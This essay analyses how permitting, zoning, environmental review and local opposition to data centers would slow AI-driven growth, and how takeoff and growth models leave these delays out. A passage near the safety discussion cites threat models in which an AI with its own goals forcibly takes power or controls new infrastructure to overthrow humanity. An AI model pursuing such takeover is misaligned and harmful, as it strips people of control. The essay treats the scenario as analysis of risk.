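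Software can catch many invented sources by looking them up. A real study that doesn't support the sentence citing it is harder to catch, because somebody has to read the study. An agency that skips this step may lose the time it saved in court. Acharya and colleagues say their scores don't fully reflect whether a draft would be legally defensible.

Recent changes in federal law make such mistakes less harmful to developers, because courts defer more to agencies and a flawed review generally no longer voids an approval. Opponents could still argue that an agency deserves no deference on an analysis that none of its staff checked. State courts can be less lenient, as the Imperial County case in California showed.

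### Objections written with AI

Residents can also use AI to object to projects. Objector, a British service launched in late 2025, scans planning documents for possible policy breaches and writes objection letters and speeches for a fee. Supporters say such tools help people who can't afford a planning lawyer. But some AI-written objections have cited court cases and appeal decisions that don't exist, according to Planning Portal's *Planning news 13 November 2025* (2025). Lawyers quoted in Out-Law News' *Planning system 'must keep pace' with increased AI use in objections* also say it is unclear how people are using the service.

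Planning officers must read and record even weak objections written by AI, which lengthens the process, as Longwall points out in *How AI is slowing down the planning system*. It isn't clear by how much. The government's AI tool may offset some of the extra work. Land Journal notes that the *Financial Times* described the tool as a counter to the flood of AI-written objections.

Well-founded objections may delay a project more than bad ones. Micron's neighbors had 47 days to comment on a document of more than 2,000 pages. With AI, a small group could read all of it in that time and might find a pollutant or a stream that officials had overlooked. The officials would then have to study the problem or risk losing in court. This would delay the project, although the comment period exists to catch such omissions.

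### If AI did all the thinking

Even if AI did all the analysis and writing perfectly, biologists would still have to wait for the right season to do surveys. They can survey many birds only during breeding and can identify some plants only in flower. If a developer learns in July that it needs an April survey, it must wait nine months. AI could reduce this risk by searching the reviews of nearby projects and warning the developer which species to expect. Drones and sound recorders can reduce the labor of a survey, but they can't detect birds that have already migrated.

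Legal waiting periods would remain too, unless lawmakers shortened them. They give people time to learn about a project, meet and respond, and AI can't speed up all of that. Lenders may still wait out the 150 days that opponents usually have to sue under NEPA.

Elected officials would still have to approve projects. Better documents would probably not have changed the 5–2 vote against rezoning in San Marcos, Texas, or persuaded residents of Aurora, Colorado, to accept a data center across the street.

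Faster studies could at least let a council refuse sooner. In the earlier example, a refusal in month 12 sent the developer to a new grid queue and pushed the opening to month 60. If the council had been ready to vote in month 4, the campus could have opened in month 52.

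## How do takeoff and growth models treat these delays?

The main models of AI takeoff and AI-driven growth don't include permission to build as a separate step. (Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.) Some models leave delays out, while others allow for slow investment in general. When modelers discuss regulation, they mostly mean rules on AI itself, not on where companies may build factories and data centers. The omission matters a great deal if every new factory has to wait for approval, or if agencies can approve only so many a year, but less if approvals hold up the buildout only once.

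### Where delays enter the models

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 100 percent. In the median simulation, this takes about three years. In the model, AI improves because software gets better, chips do more per dollar and companies spend more on training. AI then speeds up its own improvement as it takes over research tasks.

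The model leaves out the time between developing an AI system and putting it to use. Davidson lengthened his forecast by about 30 percent, a figure he chose by judgment, to allow for this and for other work the model omits. He expects only short lags in AI research and chip production, partly because neither deals directly with consumers, so both face fewer regulations. That may be true of a chip company that wants to use AI in its existing offices and fabs, but a company that needs a new fab faces the same reviews as Micron did in New York.

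Construction time affects Davidson's model indirectly. He assumes that worldwide spending on AI chips will double about every three years once investors recognize AI's potential, a guess based partly on how long a fab takes to build. He also includes a delay between designing better chips and producing them, because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade fabs or build new ones. He doesn't separate construction time from time spent waiting for permits.

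*GATE* (2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI, links investment in AI to automation and economic growth. It allows for delay more generally, through "adjustment costs" on computing equipment and other capital. In economics, such costs usually make investment more expensive the faster it happens. Users can raise them to represent slow permitting, and can also add a resource in fixed supply, such as land.

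Adjustment costs are an imperfect substitute for permit delays, because a company can pay them to build faster but can't pay a county to skip a public hearing. GATE also assumes that a benevolent planner makes every investment decision on behalf of one representative household. The model therefore leaves out the usual reason for a refusal, which is that the residents who live beside a data center get little benefit from it.

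Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, estimates how quickly robots could build factories that make more robots. Two methods both give an initial doubling time of roughly a year, though Davidson and Hadshar also write in one place that it could be a few years.

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly physical capital could reproduce itself. American manufacturers produce goods worth about half their physical capital each year, so in principle their capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that time by half or more. The second method is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would take five months. But new factories now take one to two years to build, and building them in weeks would be very expensive, if it were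 possible at all. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it because AI would replace the human planners and engineers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

Neither method includes time for approvals. The note mentions regulation only as something that could slow the spread of AI-directed human labor, an earlier stage. Micron waited about three times the note's doubling time for the federal decision on its New York fabs. The authors also point out that the numbers of smartphones, electric cars and solar panels have each doubled about every two years. But these products are a weak guide to how fast factories could multiply, because a new phone doesn't need zoning approval.

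*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario meant as a forecast, assumes that governments remove obstacles to construction. In the scenario, China creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant in mid-2026 to house a huge data center, and soon sends more than 80 percent of its new AI chips there. Later, governments create special economic zones where robot factories can expand without most of the usual rules. The authors don't estimate how long ordinary approvals would have taken. They say that events in 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than they describe, a range wide enough to cover many permitting delays.

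### What Erdil and Besiroglu mean by regulation

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) discusses regulation at more length than the others. Erdil and Besiroglu think that if AI can do nearly all the work people do, explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, is about as likely as not this century. They judge it "unlikely" (a probability of 10 to 33 percent) that regulation would block it, largely because countries and companies would have strong incentives to use AI.

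That estimate covers rules on training and using AI. Their examples are limits on very large training runs, bans on unsupervised AI in courtrooms and hospitals, and copyright law that restricts training data. They note that AI is easier to regulate because it needs large amounts of computing equipment, but they don't discuss zoning, environmental review or grid approvals. So the 10 to 33 percent doesn't measure the chance that local opposition and slow permits would prevent explosive growth. They leave open whether governments delay a technology for less time when it is more valuable.

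They consider land and energy separately, as physical limits. Only about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land are built up, and sunlight could supply far more energy than people now use. From these figures, they conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold before either ran short. But they include land where nobody may build. The United States has plenty of empty land for data centers, but developers still wait years for a site with power.

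Erdil and Besiroglu use China to judge how fast capital could grow. Its economy has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached about 15 percent. Explosive growth would need only twice the higher rate, with AI to help achieve it. But local officials in China have strong reasons to approve construction, so its record is weaker evidence of how fast capital could grow where a county board can reject a project.

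### How slow investment affects growth

In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu test whether delays in investment would prevent explosive growth. They assume that output, *Y*, is proportional to capital, *K*, so that *Y* = *AK*, and that people save a share *s* of output. The savings don't become new capital at once. Instead, actual investment, *I*, moves gradually toward the amount saved:

d*I*/d*t* = η(*sY* − *I*)

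The average delay is 1/η. Without any delay, the economy would grow at the rate *As*. With the delay, it grows at

*g* = (η/2) × (√(1 + 4*As*/η) − 1)

If η equals *As*, growth falls to about 62 percent of what it would have been. Erdil and Besiroglu think the delay is probably a few years, and that its effect is small enough to ignore next to the other uncertainties.

The effect could still determine whether growth counts as explosive. Under their formula, an economy that would grow by 30 percent a year with no delay grows by 18.5 percent with an average delay of 3.3 years, well below their threshold. Growth would return to 30 percent only if *As* doubled, which would require people to save twice as much or capital to be twice as productive.

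### One wait, repeated waits and a cap

In the appendix, some savings become working capital almost immediately. This describes factories poorly, because they can't operate until they have been approved and built. The calculation below uses a fixed delay instead and doesn't come from any of these works.

Suppose existing factories produce the equipment for new ones, but each new factory starts work only after an extra delay of τ years. Capital then grows according to

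*K*′(*t*) = *r* *K*(*t* − τ)

The additions this year depend on how much capital existed τ years ago. If capital grows at a steady rate *g*, then the amount τ years ago was *K*(*t*)e^(−*g*τ), which gives

*g* = *r*e^(−*g*τ)

With *r* = 0.693 a year and no delay, capital doubles every year, which is close to Forethought's estimate. A two-year delay lengthens the doubling time to two years, and a five-year delay to about 3.1 years. The doubling time increases by less than the delay because factories start new projects while earlier ones are still waiting.

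The same delay matters much more to an economy that could otherwise grow quickly.

| Delay for each new factory | Would double in 10 years | Would double in 1 year | Would double in 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 1 year | 1 week |
| 2 years | 11.3 years | 2 years | 5.3 months |
| 5 years | 13 years | 3.1 years | 10.8 months |

At an ordinary pace of growth, a two-year wait for approval is hard to see in the economic statistics. In the last column, the same wait would make growth more than 20 times slower. That column is relevant because Davidson and Hadshar think the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks. This could happen only if builders no longer needed new permission for each round of construction, or if they could fit the new machines into sites that already had permission.

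A one-time delay has a different effect. The next table compares a single wait, repeated waits, and a throughput cap, which limits how much agencies approve each year. It starts with one unit of capital that could double every year. The rows with repeated waits assume that capital is already growing at its steady rate.

| | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 32 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
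| One 2-year wait at the start | 8 | 256 | about 262,000 |
| 2-year wait for each new factory | 6 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 5-year wait for each new factory | 3 | 9 | 90 |
| At most 1 unit approved a year | 6 | 11 | 21 |

A real economy would hit other limits long before it grew a millionfold, but the comparison holds for the earlier years. A single two-year wait leaves capital at a quarter of what it would have been, but doesn't slow its growth after that. The cap allows more capital than the five-year wait for the first decade, but far less by the end of the second.

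Agencies can raise a cap on approvals by hiring. If an agency's capacity to review projects grows by 10 percent a year, the capital it approves can't grow faster than that in the long run, however fast robots can build. Larger projects also help, since one approval for a 5-gigawatt campus covers as much as ten approvals for 500-megawatt campuses.

This is also the best argument for zones like those in *AI 2027*. If a government approves a large area in advance, along with everything companies might build there, they wait for one approval instead of many. The benefit lasts until the zone is full or needs a power line from outside it.

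### When extra workers can't shorten the wait

Economists who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth often point to bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 2018 model by Aghion and colleagues in which AI automates nearly everything, but growth stays limited because some essential tasks remain hard to improve. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

Such a bottleneck limits output less if people can move to the tasks that remain. Suppose AI does unlimited work on most tasks, but a share *f* of tasks can't be automated. The parameter ρ, which is negative here, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and the more negative it is, the harder this becomes. Erdil and Besiroglu show that output rises by a factor of *f*^((1−ρ)/ρ) if people and equipment can move from the automated tasks to the others, but only by a factor of *f*^(1/ρ) if they can't.

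| Share not automated | ρ | Increase if resources can move | Increase if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 25% | −2 | 8 times | 2 times |
| 1% | −10 | 158 times | 1.6 times |

The last row is an invented case meant to resemble permitting. Approvals are a tiny share of all work, but hardly anything can substitute for a missing permit, so ρ is very negative. The case where resources can move fits a backlog, which an agency could clear with plenty of new staff. But extra staff can't shorten a 30-day comment period or make the bird breeding season start sooner, so the last column is the better guide to those delays.

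The row overstates the effect on the whole economy, because factories that already have permits can keep producing. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider values of ρ below −2 to be outside the usual range, though they rely on estimates for capital and labor, not permits. They argue that most such bottlenecks would still allow a very large increase in output. That argument is weaker for steps where the law sets the waiting time.

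### Software can improve while construction waits

AI companies can improve their software without new buildings. They can test new training methods in existing data centers, and a better method lets the same chips produce a more capable model. They can also replace old chips with new ones in an existing building if it has enough power and cooling.

Davidson's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much progress would continue. He measures progress by "effective compute", the amount of computing used to train a model multiplied by the quality of the software. He expects the effective compute of the largest training run to grow tenfold about every two and a half years in the period after companies can no longer give that run a larger share of the world's chips and before AI begins to speed up research. Only about a quarter of this comes from growth in chip spending, and the rest comes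 from better software and chips that do more per dollar.

If slow approvals kept worldwide spending on AI chips flat, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take about 10 years instead of 7.5, based on Davidson's numbers. Once AI did much of the research, software would improve faster and construction would account for an even smaller share of progress.

Software progress may or may not keep accelerating without more hardware. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) considers what would happen if AI companies got no more computing equipment and no more human researchers, a scenario close to a complete halt in construction. He finds that progress would keep accelerating only if both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it does per chip grew fast enough.

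Tadepalli expresses both the share of tasks and research per chip as rates of return that have to be above 1. Recent data suggest a return of about 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for research per chip. The second is barely enough, and its plausible range runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress keeps accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations.

His model counts only the computing needed to run AI researchers, not the computing they would need for experiments and for training new models. A shortage of data centers could therefore stop the acceleration even where his conditions are met. Davidson also gives this as a reason software progress might stall, though he thinks it would more likely than not keep accelerating by itself once AI could do all cognitive work.

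The rest of the economy could also gain something without new construction. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates that unlimited AI thinking would raise GDP about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed fixed. His summary puts the increase at about sixfold and calls his assumption about this bottleneck a "wild guess". Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could increase physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. Roughly a factor of two would come from more productive workers, three from better-run companies and two from office workers moving to manual jobs. Much of this increase could happen in existing factories, though some factories would need new permits to produce more.

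Robot production could also start without many new sites, because companies could convert existing factories. They have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far. Approvals would become a serious limit only after companies ran out of plants to convert.

Forethought expects AI's thinking to accelerate before the physical economy does, because software is easier to copy and improve than factories. Slow approvals would widen the gap. By the time companies applied to build thousands of robot factories, they might already have AI that was better than people at most cognitive work, and they could use it to prepare the applications and look for ways around the rules.

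Such delays would have mixed effects on safety. Davidson and Hadshar note that many of the ways AI could overthrow humanity require it to control new physical infrastructure, so delaying that infrastructure could give people more time to respond. But people would also see fewer signs of how capable AI had become. The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes the speed at which AI's abilities grow from the speed at which it changes the world, and warns that regulation can make the second lag behind the first. In the report's extreme case, rules prevent almost all economic effects of AI until a system with its own goals forcibly takes power. Davidson thinks it plausible that AI will become capable of killing everyone before it adds $10 trillion a year to the world economy. If he is right, governments that rely on growth figures or factory construction for a warning could get it too late.

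## Would governments waive the rules in an AI race?

National governments would probably waive many of their own rules, as the US government has already begun to do, but they would find it harder to waive those set by state and local governments. American towns, states and courts can still stop a project that the president wants, and in 2026 many voters asked them to block projects.

### The argument from incentives

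Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI with nuclear energy and nuclear weapons. Regulation has held back nuclear energy in many countries. Governments also coordinate to control nuclear weapons, but with less success, since more countries have acquired them anyway. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to look more like arms control, because AI could be worth far more than nuclear power and could give one country an overwhelming military advantage. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, but a country had no substitute for nuclear weapons if it gave them up while its enemy kept them.

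Britain tried to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and in the 1840s Britain repealed the bans. This is good evidence that a valuable technology is hard to confine to one country, but weaker evidence about permits, because a county can block a factory on a particular site much more easily than customs officers can stop blueprints from leaving the country.

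The factories that made American nuclear weapons are a closer precedent for construction. In November 1950, a few months into the Korean War, the US government announced a plant at Savannah River, South Carolina, to make plutonium and tritium for bombs. About 6,000 people had to leave, including the whole town of Ellenton, and the first reactor started up in December 1953. The cleanup is still going on, and the Energy Department now wants to put an AI data center on the site.

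### Does delay shrink as value rises?

Erdil and Besiroglu leave open whether regulatory delay follows a power law in a technology's value. In symbols, that would mean

*D* = *cV*^(−*k*)

where *D* is the delay, *V* is the value, *c* is a constant and *k* measures how strongly value shortens the delay. If *k* is 0, value makes no difference. If *k* is 0.5, a technology 100 times as valuable waits a tenth as long, so a 24-month approval takes 2.4 months. If *k* is 0.25, it takes 7.6 months.

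Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line with slope −*k*, which researchers could fit to real cases. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest looking at economic history but point out that few technologies, if any, have raised output tenfold.

Permitting records offer many more cases, though over a much narrower range of project values. A researcher could add each project's expected revenue to the Council on Environmental Quality's dates for impact statements, then compare projects reviewed by the same agency. The data would need to include abandoned projects, or the worst delays would be missing. The comparison would also need to account for size, because larger projects usually do more damage and attract more opponents, which could hide any effect of a project's value on its review time.

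Another test is to follow one kind of project whose value suddenly changed. Germany's government, for example, rushed gas terminals through once Russia cut its deliveries. Regulators also authorized the first Covid vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

Governments don't always waive rules when many lives may be at stake. In 2000, scientists announced golden rice, which they had engineered to supply vitamin A to poor children. The Philippines didn't approve it for farming until 2021, and a court revoked the approval in 2024. Its benefits are disputed, but its supporters have always claimed that it would save many lives.

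In the German and vaccine cases, the officials who gave approval and the voters they answered to expected to benefit within months, but the children who would have eaten golden rice had little political influence. So *V* should probably measure a project's value to the people who can block it. For a data center, that value may be close to zero even if AI is worth trillions of dollars to the world.

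### Federal speed and local refusal

The past two years are a partial test of the argument from incentives. Computing capacity became much more valuable, and the federal government responded roughly as Erdil and Besiroglu would predict. It sped up reactor licensing, offered federal land and passed the permitting act that Trump signed in December.

States and towns added restrictions instead. New York paused permits for large data centers, and many more local opposition groups formed. Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) reports that Texas governor Greg Abbott had called his state "the epicenter of AI development", yet he halted grid connections and then permits. Denton, near Dallas, joined the cities with a moratorium in December, CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* reports.

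Better AI may make refusals more likely. In CBS News' exit poll, reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters opposed a data center in their community. Voters who thought AI would help society were more open to one. If more capable systems frighten more people, opposition could grow as the buildout becomes more valuable. The events of 2026 can't settle this, because developers also proposed many more sites that year.

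Courts have been wary of claims that national security or an emergency justifies an exception, as the rulings on xAI's turbines and Michigan's Campbell coal plant showed. Even during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills to keep them running, because Congress hadn't given him the power. Such rulings mainly limit a president who acts without Congress. Congress could still pass a waiver, so elections matter more than the courts.

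### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. They have 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173 (Commander, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*, 2026), and Louisiana will fill the last two in runoffs on December 12. They gained nine Senate seats and will hold 56 of 100 (The Rio Times, *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers*, 2026). If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so with their current seats Democrats would need 30 more House votes and 11 more Senate votes. Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto", though he also expects to make some deals (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026).

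In the CBS exit poll, large majorities nationally and in every contested Senate state opposed a data center in their community, and more than half of voters called data centers a major factor in their vote. NBC put that share at 56 percent, and the Associated Press reported that about a quarter of voters called the issue "crucial". All three outlets were probably reporting results from the same poll. A Reuters report in The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* says the polling firm SSRS surveyed voters for a group that included the major television networks and the Associated Press.

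Other issues mattered more to voters. Nearly nine in ten called the cost of living a major or crucial factor, according to the same Reuters report. Asked to name the single most important issue, voters ranked the economy first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026).

The poll also can't show how many votes the issue changed. Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, but many would have done so anyway. Most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area, and they still voted mainly for Republicans. CBS News (2026) calls the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". One Minnesota seat was won by 317 votes, so data centers may have decided a few close races, but so could almost any other issue. Democrats would very probably have won the House without the data center issue.

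Local referendums are better evidence of what voters think about data centers, because they dealt only with that issue. Voters approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 referendums with complete counts, according to polling firm figures cited by the Associated Press. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) puts the average margin at 49 percentage points. Conservative Edgewater, Florida, and liberal Alhambra, California, both voted for a ban. Towns with strong opposition are the most likely to hold such a vote, so the margin in a national vote would be smaller.

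Politicians may act on the belief that supporting data centers loses elections, whether or not it is true. In Wisconsin, David Crowley began his campaign for governor opposed to any moratorium. He came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent, and he won. Data Center Watch found that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor it examined favored tighter rules, including 12 who favored bans or moratoria.

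Governors control state permits, so these results could slow construction before Congress does anything. Morgan Stanley expects state rules to divide the country into areas that are open to new data centers and areas that aren't, according to the Associated Press. The effect on total construction would then depend on how much spare power the open states have.

### What a security shock could change

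Congress waived environmental review for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline after the 1973 oil crisis began. Environmental groups had won an injunction against the pipeline in 1970, partly under NEPA. In July 1973 the Senate voted to end such lawsuits, with Vice President Spiro Agnew breaking a 49–49 tie. Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States that October, and in November the Senate passed the final act 80–5, though that vote covered the whole act, not just the waiver. Even with the waiver, oil didn't flow until June 1977.

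A broader waiver followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. The REAL ID Act of 2005 lets the secretary of homeland security set aside any law that would slow the construction of border barriers, and it limits courts to hearing constitutional objections. Congress attached the act to a bill funding the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Senate passed that bill 100–0. But the Constitution still required the government to pay for the private land it took, and in Texas buying or condemning that land often took years.

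A similar clause for data centers could remove both zoning and environmental review. Congress would probably pass one only after something like a Chinese attack on Taiwan, or clear evidence that a rival had much stronger AI. A war isn't always enough. Most voters in the exit poll thought the United States was wrong to attack Iran in 2026, and there was no sign that the war made them more willing to accept data centers.

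A shock could also come from AI itself. Erdil and Besiroglu think that large, visible failures, with AI systems doing things their makers never intended, might scare people into regulating AI. After such a failure, Congress would be more likely to add rules than to waive them.

### Would authoritarian governments build faster?

In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. Such a country could lose the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the work people do) and still come to dominate industry. They also consider whether an economy twice the size of its rival's could be 30 years ahead in technology, which would be enough for military dominance.

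The growth formula from the previous section shows how large the effect of faster approvals could be. Suppose capital could double every year without delays. If each new factory in a democracy waits two extra years for approval, capital there doubles every two years. If the wait in an authoritarian country is six months, capital there doubles about every 1.3 years. If the authoritarian country started with half as much capital as the democracy, it would catch up in less than four years and have twice as much in about seven and a half.

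This result depends on the authoritarian government being faster. Central control explains only part of China's speed, and democracies could copy much of the rest. Authoritarian governments also stop projects for reasons of their own, as China did with its inland reactors. A ruling party might hesitate even more over AI-run industry if it feared losing control of it.

The new factories also have to be useful, unlike the Chinese data centers that sat idle after quick approval. A reader commented under the Forethought episode that AI might be able to do the calculations that markets do now, but a planner may have no way to learn what people want without prices. This objection is weaker for weapons, because the government is the customer and knows what it wants to buy.

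Democracies can also mobilize. In 1944 American factories built about 96,000 military aircraft, more than Germany and Japan combined. But the United States had the world's largest economy and time to convert it, and the Soviet Union also produced weapons on a huge scale. A late start would be more damaging in an industrial explosion. If capital doubled every 1.3 years, the authoritarian country's stock would nearly triple while its rival spent two years debating a waiver.

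The argument that approvals will matter this much is therefore strongest if growth becomes very fast and democracies change their rules only after they have fallen behind. It also assumes that more factories mean better technology, which doesn't follow if the extra factories are copies of existing ones.

### Delay on purpose

Some politicians want to slow the buildout so that the law can catch up with AI. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed "comprehensive AI legislation" that expressly ended the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

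That later law would have to make AI safe, protect workers and prevent harm to electricity customers and the environment. The bill would also restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections, Converge Digest reports. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes the aim as slowing AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up".

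When the bill was introduced, it was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to KIRO 7 (2026). The midterms brought it more support. *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026) reports that several leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium in mid-November. At least 47 winning candidates for Congress ran on a moratorium, according to *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* by Slade, Stockton and colleagues. That is far short of a majority, and Trump could veto the bill if it passed.

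Some supporters of a pause on data center construction also want limits on AI itself. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* calls for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants the same ban and a pause in developing advanced AI, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*.

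A moratorium has two practical attractions. Inspectors can see a large construction site, while a training run inside an existing building is easy to hide. And because only a new law could end the moratorium, AI companies would have a strong reason to help pass one.

Blocking sites is a crude way to make AI safer. It would stop a data center that reads hospital scans as readily as one that trains the most dangerous models, and it would leave existing models and data centers running. Developers would also need less hardware each year to get the same result. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result in computer vision every 9 to 16 months. If the same held for the most capable models, a developer could train today's best system after a three-year moratorium on between a sixteenth and about a fifth of the hardware it needed at the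 start.

A moratorium in one country could also shift the work to another. The export limits in the bill would reduce this, but they wouldn't stop Chinese companies from using Chinese chips. Sanders's press release quotes Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, as open to slowing down if others do too (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). An American moratorium alone wouldn't meet that condition.

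Ending the moratorium could also cause trouble. If companies kept designing campuses and ordering equipment during the pause, they could build very quickly afterward, when regulators had little experience with the new systems. If Congress couldn't agree on AI legislation, the moratorium would never end.

Rules on AI itself, such as limits on the largest training runs, would address the danger more directly than a moratorium on building. Ocasio-Cortez answers that no federal law regulates AI, so the country needs to stop building until it has one. Her argument is reasonable if the moratorium would push Congress to act, but much weaker if the pause becomes a substitute for safety rules.

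### Paying the neighbors

A government or developer could pay residents instead of overruling them. Nieboer's estimate implies that avoiding a year's delay is worth nearly $500 million to the developer of a 500-megawatt campus. If so, the developer could pay 5,000 nearby households $50,000 each and still come out almost $250 million ahead.

In the 1830s, each British railway line needed an act of Parliament. The House of Lords rejected the London and Birmingham Railway in 1832 after landowners objected, but the bill passed the next year. By one well-known account, the company paid about £750,000 for land that it had expected to cost £250,000. Payments like these could shorten delays more for valuable projects, because their developers can afford to offer more.

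Two days after the midterms, OpenAI published a list of commitments to the places where it builds, the Associated Press reports. An official of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that towns with moratoria could lose tax revenue and payments from tech companies. Harwood, North Dakota, is the only place known to have voted down a restriction in November. Trish reports that local leaders there argued that restrictions would cut local revenue. Harwood has about 800 people, so each resident's share could be large. But construction was already under way, which may also have affected the vote.

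Local tax revenue is often not enough to win residents' support. In CBS polling earlier in 2026, more people expected a data center to help local tax revenue than to hurt it, yet most voters still didn't want one nearby. The revenue is spread over a whole county, but only people on a few streets have to live with the noise. Denmark deals with a similar problem by making wind developers pay an annual bonus to the households closest to new turbines.

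Payments can also offend people. In the 1990s the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of a Swiss community under consideration for a nuclear waste storage site. About 51 percent said they would accept it. When the researchers added an offer of yearly compensation, only about 25 percent did. Some residents may have seen hosting the waste as a civic duty and the money as a bribe. Few people think they have a duty to host a tech company's data center, so the effect would probably be smaller there.

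American law limits what officials can ask of developers. A council can't simply sell a rezoning, and the Supreme Court has held since 1987 that conditions on a land-use permit must be connected to the harm the project would cause. Developers can get around this by signing a voluntary contract, often called a community benefits agreement, with residents' groups. Residents would still need a guarantee that payments will continue if the company sells or closes the campus.

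Payments to the host town also don't reach people who live elsewhere on the same grid. A Cornell University study, described in CBS News's report on Denton, found that in 2025 the higher energy costs from AI data centers fell hardest on lower-income rural households. Many of them live nowhere near a data center, so they would need protection through electricity rates.

A government that overrode a town's refusal could still compensate the people living beside the new data center campus, as Taiwan compensated farmers when it cut off their irrigation in the 2021 drought.
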